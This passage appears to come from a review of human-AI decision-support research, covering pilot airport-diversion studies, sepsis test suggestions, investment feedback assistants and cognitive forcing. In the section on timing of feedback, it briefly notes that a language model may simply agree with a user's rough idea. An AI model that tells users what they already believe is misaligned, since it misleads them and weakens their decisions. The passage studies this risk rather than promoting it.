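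Designers of process-oriented support first find out which part of a decision people find hardest. For pilots, it was gathering information. Recommendations are optional and should come after the user has formed an opinion, to confirm or challenge it. The researchers regard Miller's evaluative AI as a version of this approach for decisions where the hard part is comparing hypotheses.

### What is left of the 2021 claim

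The two studies support Zhang and Hußmann's view that users care less about a system's inner workings than designers assume. None of the eight pilots in the first study asked how the system would work, and few of the 32 in the second did. The editable criteria also fit the earlier proposal that users should be able to correct an output with little effort.

But the pilots' main question differed from the one Zhang and Hußmann had attributed to users. The pilot who asks about the fuel reserve doesn't doubt that the figure is correct, so only the looser definition of output uncertainty from later in 2021 could cover her question.

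The Hanover scenario poses the same problem for the claim as the pneumonia model. The six pilots who followed the recommendation without considering the traffic apparently had too little doubt, and they needed a reminder of a fact the system lacked.

In a position paper, Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023) had already suggested putting appropriation before trust calibration. They accept that users still need to trust a system to the right degree, but think this may happen as a side effect if the system helps in small steps. The Hanover results only partly support this, since half the pilots with hints still made the mistake. The practical advice has changed less than the account of the problem, since Zhang and Hußmann already wanted designers in 2021 to change the system instead of just asking users to judge its outputs. The later work adds that users may need help with questions other than whether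 an output is correct.

### Tests for sepsis and regions of tissue

A sepsis score shows a physician how uncertain her patient's condition is, but she has to reduce that uncertainty herself. Some physicians interviewed for *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* had complained that the Epic alert came too late. The physicians also wanted to know which laboratory tests to order and when, so the researchers redesigned an existing sepsis tool to suggest tests that would reduce uncertainty about the patient's future condition.

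Suppose 100 patients each have a 25% risk of sepsis, and a test is positive in 80% of those with sepsis and 20% of those without it. It will be positive for 20 patients with sepsis and 15 without, so the risk is 57% after a positive result and about 8% after a negative one. Without the test, a calibrated confidence figure would have stayed at 25% for every patient, and an explanation might not have changed it.

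This may be the clearest example of a design that manages uncertainty without making the model more transparent. It still recommends which test to order, and a busy physician could accept that recommendation as passively as a diagnosis. The advantage is that a poor suggestion usually wastes only a blood sample and some time, unless the physician delays treatment while she waits for the result. Zhang points out in his dissertation that it is unclear how designs like this one compare with conventional recommendations.

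RAVS, the search tool that leads pathologists to suspicious regions, doesn't show whether the model classified them as tumour. It also omits the model's confidence, a figure that Zhang and Hußmann had called highly effective. Because pathologists have no answer to accept, they have to examine the regions themselves.

### Feedback on the user's own plan

Language models can respond to users' reasoning as well as their data. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested this with 21 people who chose investments on a simulated trading platform. They had to choose a diversified set from 31 funds for a rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted to invest for about ten years.

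Participants used two assistants. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy, with a short reason for each. ExtendAI first asked them to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold. If someone planned to buy an American fund and a technology fund, it might point out that both hold many of the same companies, so the plan is less diversified than it looks.

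With ExtendAI, participants ended up with slightly better diversified investments and made fewer trades. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, take this as a sign that participants better understood how to improve their plan as a whole. With RecommendAI, participants tended to consider each suggested fund separately and blame the AI when they were unhappy with the result.

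RecommendAI took less mental effort, and participants found it more insightful and easier to act on. It gave them more new ideas because it didn't start from theirs. Equal numbers preferred each assistant. The study was small and the improvement slight, so it is stronger evidence that AI can support users' own reasoning than that doing so improves their decisions. Diversification was the goal the researchers set, but it is only one part of a good investment.

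The timing of the comments matters too. According to Zhang and Reicherts, early suggestions can fix people's attention on the AI's idea, while late ones come after people have settled on a plan. They think the best time is when the user has a rough idea and is still weighing its pros and cons. But a language model may just agree with a rough idea, as a chatbot might agree with a physician's suspicion about a rash.

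An older chatbot for experienced stock investors avoided this danger by only asking questions. Zhang and Reicherts report that it led investors to consider things they had neglected, but because it followed fixed rules, some of its questions had little to do with what the investors were thinking about.

### Making people think first

Designers can also keep the recommendation and make users think before they rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such methods, which they call cognitive forcing, on decisions about nutrition. One method showed the AI's recommendation only after people had made an initial decision, and another made them wait for it. The methods reduced overreliance, but people disliked them.

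Zhang and colleagues add that people get no help from the AI while they are forming their own opinion, which is when they may need it most. Even a short compulsory wait would be hard to justify when a passenger is having a heart attack. Yet several pilots in the simulator study suggested seeing the recommendation only after they had decided. One compared this to good cockpit practice, in which the captain asks for the first officer's opinion before naming a preferred airport, because otherwise the first officer may just agree. Pilots learn this in training, which may make them more willing than most people to accept the delay.

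In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina tried withholding the AI's recommendation. People who saw both a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions about nutrition than people without help, but they didn't learn anything they could use later, even if they had made their own choice first. People who saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves also made better decisions, and they did learn. This is evidence for the benefit that Lim and colleagues hope physicians will get from explanations, and it suggests that adding a recommendation can prevent it. However, the AI was simulated, and the decisions were much simpler than most medical ones.

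In an experiment that Reicherts and colleagues describe, Ma and colleagues compared three designs. One, close to evaluative AI, listed the features for and against each possible answer. Another listed only the features that counted against the user's preferred answer, and the third recommended an answer. Each had strengths and weaknesses, and recommendations weren't always the most effective. The task was to classify short texts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a physician would weigh three diagnoses.

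An evaluative tool that set out the evidence for and against Hanover would have listed the runway, weather and ground connections, but not the traffic. It might have helped pilots only by getting them into the habit of looking for objections.

### When a recommendation is enough

Zhang accepts that recommendations may work well for easy decisions, where people know the answer or have an intuition about it and can use the AI as a second opinion. He has more doubts about hard ones, such as the hardest biographies in his experiment, though following the AI may still be best if it is much better than the user. He acknowledges that his research takes a highly positive view of human expertise and that AI might also help correct people's mistakes. Four of the pilots in the simulator made the same point, saying that a system doesn't overlook things for lack of time and could draw attention to a good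 airport that the crew doesn't know.

Users can also accept part of a recommendation and reject the rest. Sivaraman and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, gave clinicians an AI recommendation with several parts, and the clinicians adopted some and overruled others. A physician might follow the advice to give fluids but choose a different drug. To do this she needs her own view of the treatment, though she doesn't have to form it from scratch.
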